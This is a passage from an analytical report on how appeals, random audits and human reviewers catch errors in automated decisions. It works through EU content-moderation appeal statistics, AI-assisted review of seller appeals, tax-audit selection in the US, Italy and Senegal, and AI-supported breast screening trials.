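The number of remaining errors also depends on how often reviewers accept the AI's findings when it is right. In the humans-first arrangement, the AI is right in 27,620 of the 50,240 disagreements. If reviewers accepted only half of those correct findings, while still rejecting 90% of the wrong ones, 17,452 errors would remain instead of 6,404. If they always sided with the moderator, 29,000 errors would remain, the same number as without the AI.

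The last uncertainty is how volume affects reviewers' accuracy. The fall from 90% to 82% was invented, and real reviewers might lose much more accuracy, or hardly any, when their time per post is halved. A platform could test this before choosing an arrangement by having its reviewers judge posts with known answers at both speeds.

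## Whether appeals find the errors in content moderation

By February 2026, people in the EU had appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms had reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million. The European Commission presented these reversals as a gain for users in *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). But it did not say how many decisions the platforms had made or how many wrong ones nobody appealed, so we can't tell from the 30% what share of the errors users found.

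Most of these errors are made under the platforms' own rules. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced a platform's terms and conditions rather than removing content reported as illegal.

### Who makes the first decision

On the largest platforms, software makes most first decisions. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025. These included videos, adverts, shop listings and, for the first time in these counts, comments. Automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content before any person had seen it, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million as platform details 112 million content*.

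Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of unpaid content in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81% of them automatically. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows that this share varies widely by type of violation.

| Reason for removal | Items removed | Removed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
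| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |

Without spam, the automated share falls to 66%. Facebook therefore already divides its cases, at least roughly, with software handling easily recognised categories and people still making most of the removals that depend on what someone meant. For example, a moderator would probably see an angry comment about a politician before Facebook removed it as a threat.

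### Complaints and reversals

In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard combined platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The services that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million internal complaints and fully or partly reversed the original decision in 39% of them. The reports, published in February 2026, were the first that had to use a common template. Earlier reports used different categories and file formats, which made them hard to compare (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation*, 2026).

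| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Instagram | 8.7 million | 39.9% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Facebook | 6.6 million | 30.1% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but disclosed no outcomes. The 39% also combines very different disputes, such as a shop contesting the removal of a product and a user contesting the removal of a joke. The combined rate for the five social platforms in the table is 35%.

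At the other extreme, Apple reversed only 8 of 370 appealed account decisions, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions*. A low rate like Apple's or YouTube's could mean that the first decisions were good, reviewers rarely change their minds, or many of the appeals were hopeless.

### How many decisions people appeal

An appeal rate can only be calculated from complaints and decisions of the same kind and period, and published figures rarely match in both. TikTok's figures come closest, with 15.4 million complaints and 112 million removals in the same half-year, a ratio of 14%. The appeal rate for removals is probably lower, because people can also complain about suspended accounts and rejected reports.

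For Facebook, complaints in the second half of 2025 equaled 28% of removals in the first half. This isn't an appeal rate, because the two figures cover different periods and some complaints may concern accounts or the 10.1 million listings that Facebook removed from its Marketplace.

When YouTube sent its reviewers home in 2020 because of the pandemic, it let software remove more videos without a human check and accepted more mistakes on sensitive subjects such as violent extremism. It reported removing more than 11 million videos between April and June, nearly twice as many as in the previous quarter. Users appealed fewer than 3% of these removals. YouTube reinstated about half of the appealed videos, up from about a quarter before the change.

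Appeals therefore reversed at most about 1.5% of the removals. The jump in reinstatements was a useful warning that the software was making more mistakes, but it didn't show how many.

Appeal rates can be low even when the stakes are high. In Medicare Advantage, the US health insurance plans discussed earlier, patients or their doctors appealed a little over 11% of refusals in 2024, according to KFF. The rate was this low even though these patients may be waiting for treatment and often have a doctor who knows the rules and can file the appeal. Insurers reversed more than 80% of the appealed refusals, at least in part.

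### Comparing appeals with measured errors

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, now publishes an error rate as well as appeal figures. According to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), worldwide, more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about one in ten was a mistake. In the EU, by comparison, Meta reversed 30% of the decisions that people contested on Facebook and 40% on Instagram.

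These figures give a rough estimate of how well appeals pick out errors. If 10% of Facebook's removals are wrong, there are nine correct removals for every wrongful one. About 2.3 complaints fail for every one that succeeds. If every complaint concerned a removal and reviewers always decided correctly, users whose posts were wrongly removed would be about 3.9 times (9 ÷ 2.3) as likely to appeal as users whose posts were correctly removed. The same calculation for Instagram gives 4.4.

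Neither assumption is quite true, and the error rates are worldwide figures for a single quarter. The estimates still support the modest version of Shavell's argument, that wronged people are noticeably more likely to appeal, but they can't show what share of wronged people appeal. The ratio would be four whether 20% of wronged users and 5% of the others appealed, or only 4% and 1%.

TikTok's figures are harder to reconcile. The company reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions later proved accurate, which implies about 2.5 million mistakes among roughly 105 million automated removals. Yet it reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. Even if users had appealed all 2.5 million mistakes and won, 4.6 million reversals would remain unexplained. The totals alone don't show whether some of these concerned human decisions or suspended accounts, or whether TikTok missed many mistakes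 when it measured accuracy.

An independent error rate also depends on how accurately people or software label the sample. Meta's estimate of how often users see nudity on its platforms rose in the third quarter of 2025. The company said this was largely because changes in reviewers' training and procedures altered how they labelled the sample. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that the company has begun using AI to help measure the amount of violating content. If similar models remove posts and label the sample, the measurement will miss the mistakes they have in common.

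Software can also go wrong suddenly. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals on Meta's platforms. Appeals should be good at revealing this kind of fault because complaints rise quickly when many people lose content at once, which doesn't happen when an error affects a few people every day.

### When the reviewer has no evidence

Few users take their complaints on to an out-of-court dispute body. Maynard counted 14,989 of these disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints with a disclosed outcome. This ratio is approximate because some disputes may involve services that did not disclose complaint outcomes. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform.

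That percentage probably includes many cases in which nobody outside the platform saw the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, began with a grant from the trust that administers Meta's Oversight Board (Tech Policy Press, 2025). It first checks that a dispute is eligible and asks the platform for the content. Once the content arrives, the Centre's staff compare the decision with the platform's rules. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the Centre may issue a "default decision" in the user's favour.

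According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*, its staff reviewed the content in 2,907 decisions and overturned 59% of them. The Centre decided another 7,378 cases by default, but a default decision is not evidence that the platform made a mistake. Counting these cases as wins for users raises their success rate to 88%, close to Maynard's figure for all the outside bodies.

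The chance of a real review depended heavily on the type of dispute.

| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removal of a post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Decision to leave a post up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

If a post is still online, the Centre can view it through the link the user supplies. Once a platform has removed a post, it may hold the only copy. A suspended user may not know which post caused the suspension, so the platform also has to identify the post. Platforms sometimes told the Centre that they couldn't find the content, or sent only the short description from the user's profile.

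A reviewer who can't see the content can't tell whether the first decision was right, but can still rule for the user, rule for the platform or decline to rule. Ruling for the platform would reward it for withholding the content. Ruling for the user is like a court's judgment against a defendant who never responds, except that platforms are free to ignore the ruling.

Making default decisions binding would give platforms a strong reason to send the content. But it would also restore some accounts that deserved suspension, since the Centre agreed with the platform in about 65% of the suspensions it could examine. That figure is uncertain because the cases where platforms sent content may not be typical.

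Winning after a full review doesn't guarantee a remedy either. The Centre issued more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society organisations and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. Meta did restore a photographer's artistic nude in March 2026, after the photographer, who is in Czechia, disputed Facebook's removal of it in December 2025.

Appeals Centre Europe received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026 and overturned 74% of the decisions for which it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). The rise from 59% may reflect a change in the kinds of disputes rather than more mistakes by platforms. Fraud and scams became the largest category of eligible disputes between April and September, and the Centre had overturned 80% of the first 45 cases it decided in which platforms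 had left suspected scams online. The Centre could still review almost no content from Google, which provided two of the more than 850 items it requested during the year.

Regulators have put more pressure on the platforms' internal systems. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* that Meta had four months to carry out legally binding commitments to make it easier to report content and challenge decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, objected that the commitments do not solve the problem of unjustified account suspensions. More people may now complain, but a suspended user who turns to an outside body will still need Meta to supply the evidence.

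### Complaints about posts left up

Disputes about posts left up start when a platform rejects a user's report. In the first half of 2025, users in the EU sent Facebook about 654,000 notices of allegedly illegal content, and Facebook removed or restricted content in response to 19% of them. More than half a million notices led to no action, and the sender might contest any of those decisions.

Meta says that people, not software, review these notices, although they apply the original decision to duplicates. Human review doesn't prevent disputes about posts left up, but the low rate of action may also reflect poor notices. "Trusted flaggers", organisations officially recognised for their expertise in spotting illegal content, sent 401 notices in the same period, and Facebook removed content in response to 79% of them.

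Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 1,433 decisions in which a platform had left up alleged hate speech and overturned 1,006 of them (70%). For alleged misinformation, it overturned 96 of 310 (31%). These percentages cover only the decisions it reviewed, so they don't measure how often platforms make errors overall.

Three civil society groups brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 disputes about posts that platforms had left up and in which the Centre saw the content. One of them, digiQ, works on digital safety in Slovakia, and the Centre agreed with it in 84% of its cases. Most of its disputes concerned hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platforms had never assessed.

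A user who sees a single insult may report it and move on, but an organisation that collects hundreds can show that a platform is failing in a particular language. The Centre passed examples from all three groups to the Commission for a report on wider risks. Such organisations do some of an auditor's work, but they can't replace a random audit because they search where they expect to find violations.

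An appeal may also come too late or change nothing. In March 2026, the non-profit Vigilia Tech disputed hundreds of racist comments on Instagram about a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. The Centre overturned Meta's decisions in all of the first 20 cases it reviewed, yet several of the comments remained online.

### Discouraging hopeless appeals

Platforms may temporarily stop handling complaints from people who repeatedly file "manifestly unfounded" ones, after warning them. According to Maynard, platforms imposed about 1.65 million of these suspensions in the second half of 2025. YouTube imposed 1.52 million of them, or about 22 for every 100 complaints it decided. Platforms imposed only 438 suspensions for unfounded reports about other people's content.

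Many of these complaints may have been baseless, and removing them gives reviewers more time for the rest. But a suspended user can't appeal if the platform later makes a real mistake. The number of appeals would then fall even if first decisions had not improved. YouTube could check this by sampling complaints from suspended users and counting how many had merit.

A gentler approach is to make appealing take a little more effort. Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AppealMod* on Reddit, where volunteer moderators run individual communities and can ban people from them. Moderators told the researchers that a banned user could send an appeal in seconds, but investigating one took moderators far longer.

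The researchers built a bot that asked each user who appealed to fill in a form about their past behaviour and the community's rules. Moderators saw the appeal only after the user completed the form, which took about five minutes. They then decided the case themselves and could talk to the user as before.

The experiment ran for four months in 2022 in r/pics, a photo-sharing community with more than 29 million members. When banned users appealed, it randomly assigned them, 880 in all, to the usual process or the new one.

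| | Usual process | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| People who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators granted | 48 | 42 |
| Granted, as a share of those seen | 11% | 32% |

The form cut the moderators' queue by 70%, but they still granted nearly as many appeals. It discouraged abusive users most. Only 9% of users whose first message was rated toxic by software completed the form, compared with 33% of the others. Users whose first message resembled past successful appeals were also more likely to complete it. Moderators replied to 80% of the appeals they saw, up from 60%.

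The difference between 48 and 42 is small enough to be due to chance, but the true effect could also be larger. With so few successful appeals, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of half of them to a gain of nearly a quarter. A platform that cared about wrongful bans would need a larger trial before concluding that the form does not reduce successful appeals.

A successful appeal in r/pics doesn't necessarily mean the ban was a mistake. Moderators wanted to know whether users had reflected on their behaviour and understood the rules, so they could forgive someone they had rightly banned. Questions that reveal remorse may be less useful to someone who did nothing wrong. A better form for wrongful removals would ask what the platform misunderstood and let the user explain the context.

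### When AI hears the appeal

Making appeals easier creates a staffing problem. At the reading speed assumed earlier, reviewing the 45.3 million complaints from the second half of 2025 would have kept about 5,000 people busy for those six months. Reviewing Google Search's complaints would have required another 2,000. European law lets software do much of this work under staff supervision.

Meta is already moving more review to AI. In January 2025 it announced changes to allow more speech, and by the third quarter it was using automated systems more selectively to reduce mistakes. In December it said it would move to more advanced language models over the next few years. In one test, these models had detected fake celebrity accounts better than Meta's existing software and human reviewers. Meta expects to need less human review for work the models can handle and to focus people on the most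 sensitive and difficult cases. It had begun deploying the more advanced systems by March 2026.

Meta's announcements concern content review in general, but Du, Li and Huang (2026), in *Reviewing the Reviewer*, tested AI on appeals. The appeals came from sellers on a large online marketplace contesting restrictions on their accounts. One employee had already rejected each appeal, and a more senior "checker" was to review it. The AI's task was to reach the same decision as the checker.

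The researchers found that checkers often reverse a rejection because they carry out checks that the first reviewer didn't, such as confirming that an invoice is genuine. A language model given only the first reviewer's file doesn't have the results of these checks, and may invent a plausible reason, such as that the documents look authentic.

The system breaks past cases into the evidence, the checks, what each check established and the final decision. For a new appeal, it finds similar cases, identifies which checks settled them and looks for the evidence needed to repeat those checks. If critical evidence is missing, such as a supplier's original invoice, it requests it instead of guessing.

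| Method | Agreement with human checkers |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 70.8% |
| Language model that can ask for more information | 87.5% |
| Full system with structured past cases | 95.8% |

These percentages correspond to 17, 21 and 23 out of 24 cases, so the offline test was probably very small. In a later trial on live appeals, the full system agreed with the checker in 132 of 136 cases. It never approved a seller whom the checker rejected. In three of the four disagreements, it asked for more information where the checker rejected the appeal. In the fourth, it rejected a seller whom the checker reinstated.

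Agreement with checkers doesn't prove that a decision was right, and a live test with 136 cases can't show how often a rare but serious mistake would occur. The trial also depended on checkers who could use internal tools and inspect stock, which the AI couldn't. Still, the largest improvement came from letting the model ask for missing evidence. Appeals Centre Europe can also ask platforms for missing evidence, but in 72% of its decisions in the year to March 2026 it had to rule without the content.

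## Errors that nobody appeals in tax audit selection

Nobody appeals when a tax agency fails to audit an evader, because tax evasion rarely has a victim who knows about it. Users, by contrast, can contest a platform's decision to leave a post up. The agency can at least discover that an audit was needless, because the audit itself should show that nothing was wrong.

### From score to audit

Most of the IRS's AI tools for finding evasion and fraud give an official a score or a recommendation, and the official decides whether to pursue the case, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

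In one large US programme, software selected tax returns for audit and no examiner reviewed its choices. The programme covered the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that depends on their earnings and number of children. In recent years, 40% or more of the audits of individuals have concerned returns that claim the credit. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that the programme used fixed rules and risk scores to select about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited for 2014.

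The IRS conducts about 70% of its audits by mail. It sends a letter asking the taxpayer to prove a particular claim, such as that a child lived with them for more than half the year. If no answer arrives by the deadline, the IRS generally disallows the claim. About two-thirds of EITC audits take place before the IRS pays the refund, so the family has to wait for the money even if the claim is correct.

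The share of audits that end in "no change" is the closest thing a tax agency has to a running measure of how often it wrongly acts against taxpayers, but it can be too low. If a family entitled to a tax credit doesn't answer the audit letter, it loses the money, and the agency records the audit as having found an error.

A low no-change rate can also be a bad target. Suppose an agency can audit 100 returns. In one group of taxpayers, 95% of returns contain an error of $500, and in another, 70% contain an error of $20,000. Auditing the first group gives a no-change rate of 5% and finds $47,500. Auditing the second gives a no-change rate of 30% and finds $1.4 million.

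The IRS closed 497,621 audits in fiscal year 2025 and recommended $26.8 billion in additional tax, according to its *Compliance presence*. A year earlier, it closed 505,514 and recommended $29 billion (IRS, 2025). It has audited 6.6% of the 2021 returns that reported income of $10 million or more, but 0.9% of those that reported $1 million to $5 million. The highlights that accompany the 2025 totals don't include the number of no-change results or appeals, so they don't show how well the IRS chose which returns to audit.

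Appeal figures would be little help in judging audit selection, because taxpayers can appeal the extra tax but not the decision to audit them. The figures may not even show how many taxpayers accept the result. In Italy, about 7% of audited taxpayers appeal and another 37% neither pay nor appeal in time, according to *Refining public policies with machine learning* by Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues. Some of that 37% can't pay, and others don't respond.

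### Learning only from the cases someone chose

A model trained on past audits learns only from returns that somebody decided to audit. Economists call this the selective labels problem. It can cause a model to flag some taxpayers too often and miss others it should flag.

Suppose 10% of the 10,000 landlords in a tax agency's records evade tax. Inspectors have audited 100 of these landlords, all after tip-offs from former tenants, and found 60 evaders. A model trained on the audited returns and their outcomes, but not the tip-offs, estimates that 60% of landlords evade tax and sends inspectors to many honest ones. Those audits leave the tax owed unchanged, and the next version of the model can be trained on the results.

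Suppose inspectors have never audited a driving instructor. The model has no evidence that driving instructors evade tax, so it may give them all low scores. Inspectors then don't audit them, so the next version of the model has no evidence either. The agency gradually corrects its mistake about landlords, but it could go on indefinitely missing driving instructors who evade tax.

Random audits can break this cycle. A random sample of 100 landlords would include about ten evaders, and a random sample of all taxpayers would eventually include some driving instructors. Under its National Research Program, the IRS takes a random sample from each of several groups of taxpayers and checks each return almost line by line. For 2010 to 2014, it audited about 13,500 to 15,500 returns a year this way, roughly one in every 10,000 filed. For 2014, these were about 2% of all audited returns.

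Random audits put many honest people through an unusually thorough examination and find far less evasion per audit than a good model would. Elzayn and his co-authors note that the known inaccuracies in these audits are concentrated among people with the highest incomes. A model trained on the random sample may therefore still underestimate how much the richest taxpayers hide.

### Too few people to act on the scores

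The IRS had 126 AI projects in June 2025, up from the ten it listed in August 2022, although part of the increase came from adding older projects to the list. Of the 126 projects, 43 dealt with tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. GAO found that the IRS was losing the people it needed to run them. The IRS's research unit lost 63 AI staff between January and May 2025, about a tenth of the unit's employees, and the team that oversees AI lost more than three-quarters of its members.

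The number of IRS staff who carry out audits and collect tax fell even further, from 27,217 in fiscal year 2024 to 17,517 by 10 January 2026, according to CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35 percent in FY 2025*. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) reported that the agency started about 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal year 2025, and that its small-business division put new audits on hold from March until the end of September. Revenue from audits fell from about $10 billion to $6.5 billion. The number of audits closed barely changed, probably because many had begun before the cuts.

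An official told GAO that the IRS might never deploy one model that ranks returns for audit, because the programme might no longer have staff to do the audits. A good ranking is still valuable when examiners can take fewer cases, because it matters more which ones they take. But someone has to audit the returns to find any evasion.

The cuts will also affect future models. IRS officials told GAO that fewer audits would mean fewer results to learn from, and that the agency might lack the data to retrain its models when a new tax law changes how people behave. This makes random audits more important, but a short-staffed agency will be tempted to cut them first because they bring in the least money.

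Automated matching needs fewer examiners than auditing does. The IRS compares returns with what employers, banks and others report, and contacts taxpayers about differences. It closed 987,460 of these cases in fiscal year 2025, and another 592,773 in which it used the same kind of information to calculate the tax of people who had filed no return. Together, these cases outnumbered audits by more than three to one but produced about a third as much additional tax. Matching can't detect cash income that no one else reported.

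The IRS also has an AI tool that analyses past appeals to improve later audits. Cohen and colleagues hoped for this sort of feedback, but it comes only from people the IRS audited.

### Replacing the least promising audits in Italy

Battaglini and his co-authors tested a way to use AI to check a tax agency's audit selections. They studied Italian sole traders, whose returns had about a 2% chance of an audit. Their data covered around 19 million returns for 2007 to 2012 and 257,701 audits. They trained a model on the results of 80% of the audits of 2007 to 2009 returns and tested it on the rest.

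The model predicted individual taxpayers' evasion poorly, explaining only 13% of the variation in the test sample, but it ranked groups of returns well. The 10% of audits with the lowest predicted evasion accounted for only 3.1% of the evasion the agency detected.

To learn what better-chosen audits would have found, the researchers needed results for returns that the agency had passed over. Italian inspectors have five years to audit a return, so the researchers took audits from the first three years, discarded those with the lowest predictions, and replaced them with returns that inspectors in the same office did not audit until the fourth or fifth year. These returns had been available earlier and had not changed, so an earlier audit should have found the same evasion.

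| What happens to the least promising 10% of audits | Detected evasion | Evasion recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | −3.1% | −2.8% |
| Replaced with average audits | +6.5% | +7.4% |
| Replaced with the model's choice of later audits | +39% | +29% |
| Replaced with the model's choice of all other returns | +83% | +65% |

The last row is speculative because it relies on the model's own predictions for returns that nobody audited. The third row uses real audit results, but every replacement was a return that an inspector eventually chose. It therefore shows that the model can improve on the order in which inspectors take their cases, but not how well the model would do if it searched the whole population alone.

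The study therefore supports using AI as a checker more strongly than as the sole selector. Inspectors could draw up the list, and the model could flag the least promising tenth. The agency would lose little by dropping most of these cases. An audit costs it about €1,700, and the 9% of audits with the lowest predictions recovered less than they cost. Four-fifths of that group recovered nothing, either because the taxpayer owed nothing or because the agency didn't get paid in time. But removing names wouldn't catch evaders who were never on the list, so the model would also have to propose replacements.

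The agency would still have to decide whether the model should predict evasion or recovery, because large evaders often don't pay what they owe. When the researchers chose replacements by predicted evasion, detected evasion rose by 39% but the amount recovered rose by only 10%. When they chose by predicted recovery, detected evasion rose by 8% and the amount recovered rose by 29%.

Some of the gain came from auditing people with different incomes. When each replacement had to come from the same income decile as the return it replaced, the gain fell from 39% to 18%. An agency might accept the smaller gain to avoid concentrating its audits on particular income groups.

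### Inspectors against an algorithm in Senegal

Italy's study reused old audits, but Senegal's tax administration ran an experiment. According to the trial's public registration, Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr's *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (2019), inspectors may know things about local firms that aren't in any database, but letting them choose whom to audit "opens the door to discrimination".

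Inspectors selected half of the country's annual audit programme, and an algorithm selected the other half. The algorithm was a simple risk score, without machine learning, based on inconsistencies and anomalies in firms' tax declarations and third-party data. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that audits selected by the algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those selected by inspectors. They also detected 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

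The size of the difference is uncertain because it has changed as the researchers revised their analysis. *How To Target Enforcement* (2021) found similar rates of evasion in both halves, although inspectors chose larger firms and so collected more in fines. Another version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* put the shortfall in detected evasion at 89%. In an earlier summary, Brockmeyer reported that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed fewer staff. But in all these versions, the audits that inspectors chose found at least as much evasion as the algorithm's.

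The inspectors may have skipped some of the algorithm's cases because they knew the firms were poor prospects, or because they resented being told whom to audit. According to Brockmeyer's summary, observable differences between the cases don't explain the gap. Either way, inspectors who can leave a case untouched can effectively veto the algorithm's choice, whatever the official procedure. An agency that lets AI select cases could ask inspectors to record why they skipped a case, and then audit a random sample of the skipped ones.

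The researchers estimate that a more sophisticated model using machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately, and they point to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. Where records are this limited, the evidence favours letting inspectors choose whom to audit. AI could still check their lists, but it would use the same records.

Algorithms did much better on a different tax decision in the same country. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) used a digital census of property in Dakar to compare values set with more or less reliance on officials' discretion. Algorithms were significantly more accurate when measured against valuations by real estate assessors. They also treated similar properties more alike and did better at taxing expensive and cheap ones in proportion to their value. Property valuation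 may suit algorithms better than audit selection because a census can record much of what makes a building valuable, while a firm that hides its sales tries to keep the evidence out of every record.

### A disparity that no single appeal could reveal

In the United States, software already selects most EITC audits. Elzayn and his co-authors studied about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,627 ordinary audits, and found that Black taxpayers were between 2.9 and 4.7 times as likely as other taxpayers to be audited. To work out why, they used 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014.

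The estimate is a range because the IRS doesn't record race. The researchers used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the person was Black, then measured the gap in audit rates in two ways.

The first method counts a taxpayer with a 70% probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This blurs the difference between the groups, and it gave a gap of 0.81 percentage points (1.24% against 0.43%). The second fits a straight line relating the audit rate to that probability, then compares the line's two ends. It gave a gap of 1.34 points, but it tends to overstate the gap because names and neighbourhoods are also related to things like income that affect audits. The researchers checked the direction of both biases using about 2.5 million North Carolina tax records matched to voters' own statements of their race.

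Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more often than other taxpayers. But this explained only about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates. Most of the gap came from differences among EITC claimants, where Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to face an audit as other claimants. The gap remained among people who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

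The selection software had no information about race, so the researchers examined what it was used to find. According to public documents, the main EITC programme looked for people who claimed credits they weren't entitled to. The researchers used the random audits to train one model to predict overclaimed credits and another to predict all underreported tax. They then had each model select the same share of EITC returns as the IRS did.

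| How returns are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreported tax per selected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS selection for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Model predicting overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Model predicting all underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

The first model came close to the IRS's actual pattern, while the second reversed it. Overclaimed credits often involve a child who doesn't meet the rules, and this error was more common on Black claimants' returns. One likely reason is that marriage rates are lower among Black Americans, and an unmarried partner can't claim the other partner's child, even while helping to support the child. The largest amounts of underreported tax came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately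 non-Black.

The no-change rate would not have revealed the problem, because it was similar for both models: about 11% of the returns the credit model selected contained no underreporting, compared with 10% for the other model. Trying to lower that rate could make the disparity worse. In a 2023 version of the study, Elzayn and colleagues found that selecting returns to minimise no-change results tends to raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers.

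Appeals could not have revealed this pattern either. A mother who receives a letter about her son's address can argue that he lives with her, but if he doesn't, she rightly loses the appeal. She can't know that the IRS passed over a contractor who hid $60,000 of income, and knowing it would not entitle her to the credit. The researchers could find the pattern only by comparing millions of returns and using random audits to estimate what the IRS had missed.

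Having officials approve each selection would probably not have helped, because most of the selected returns did contain errors and each selection would have looked reasonable. An AI checker trained to look for overclaimed credits would have approved them too. An agency that lets AI select returns therefore needs to decide explicitly which kinds of underreporting to pursue, and use random audits to find the kinds it is missing.

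Changing that choice would be expensive for an agency short of examiners. An EITC audit costs the IRS an average of about $370 if the return has substantial business income and $23 if it doesn't. Targeting all underreported tax instead of overclaimed credits would raise the share of audits with such income from 3% to 93% and increase total costs nearly tenfold. At those costs, each dollar spent on audits uncovers about $150 in overclaimed credits under the first objective and about $30 in underreported tax under the second. The IRS could audit fewer EITC returns and concentrate on the largest cases, but it would need enough examiners who can go through a business's accounts.

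## Whether human reviewers keep what AI adds in breast screening

Unlike a tax agency, a screening programme eventually learns of many of the cancers it missed. Researchers can then check whether the AI had flagged the cancer and, if so, whether human reviewers acted on the flag.

### AI decides how many radiologists look

In the MASAI trial in southwest Sweden, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. On mammograms with high scores, the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to consider. The AI could not recall anyone for further tests.

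The table combines the screening results in Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, with the two-year follow-up in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. It omits 19 women the researchers excluded.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
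| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with almost no increase in needless recalls.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. They tested for non-inferiority, which means they decided in advance how much worse the AI arrangement could be, in this case 20%, and checked that the plausible range of results stayed within that margin. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the AI arrangement passed narrowly. The interval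 also includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Hall (2026) notes in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that the trial was too small to show that.

Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group (338 of 420 cancers) and 73.8% in the other group (262 of 355), a statistically significant difference. Participants were assigned at random, so the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers. But the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers, for a total of 65 more. Some of this difference may be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found in the other group at the next screening. Others might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis), yet they still raise the sensitivity figure. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 23 were in situ, meaning that they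 had not spread into the surrounding tissue. The trial covered only one round of screening, so its results can't show how much each explanation contributed.

It also can't separate the effects of the two things the AI did. Taking away a second reader doesn't increase the number of cancers found, so the gain probably came from the marks and scores, or from radiologists taking more care with mammograms they knew were high-risk.

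The radiologists held only 65 more consensus meetings in the AI group, according to DocWire News' *AI Screening Accuracy in MASAI Trial Reduced Screen-Reading Time for Mammography*. The AI had no vote, so if a radiologist dismissed one of its marks, there was no disagreement to settle. This kept the workload down, but it's unclear from the totals how many correct marks the radiologists dismissed.

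### AI clears low-risk mammograms alone

AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further with the same software version. In its AI process, mammograms that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal and no radiologist read them. Two radiologists read the rest with the AI's support. The trial was paired, so the mammograms of all 31,301 women went through both this process and standard double reading. Elías-Cabot and colleagues report the results in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026).

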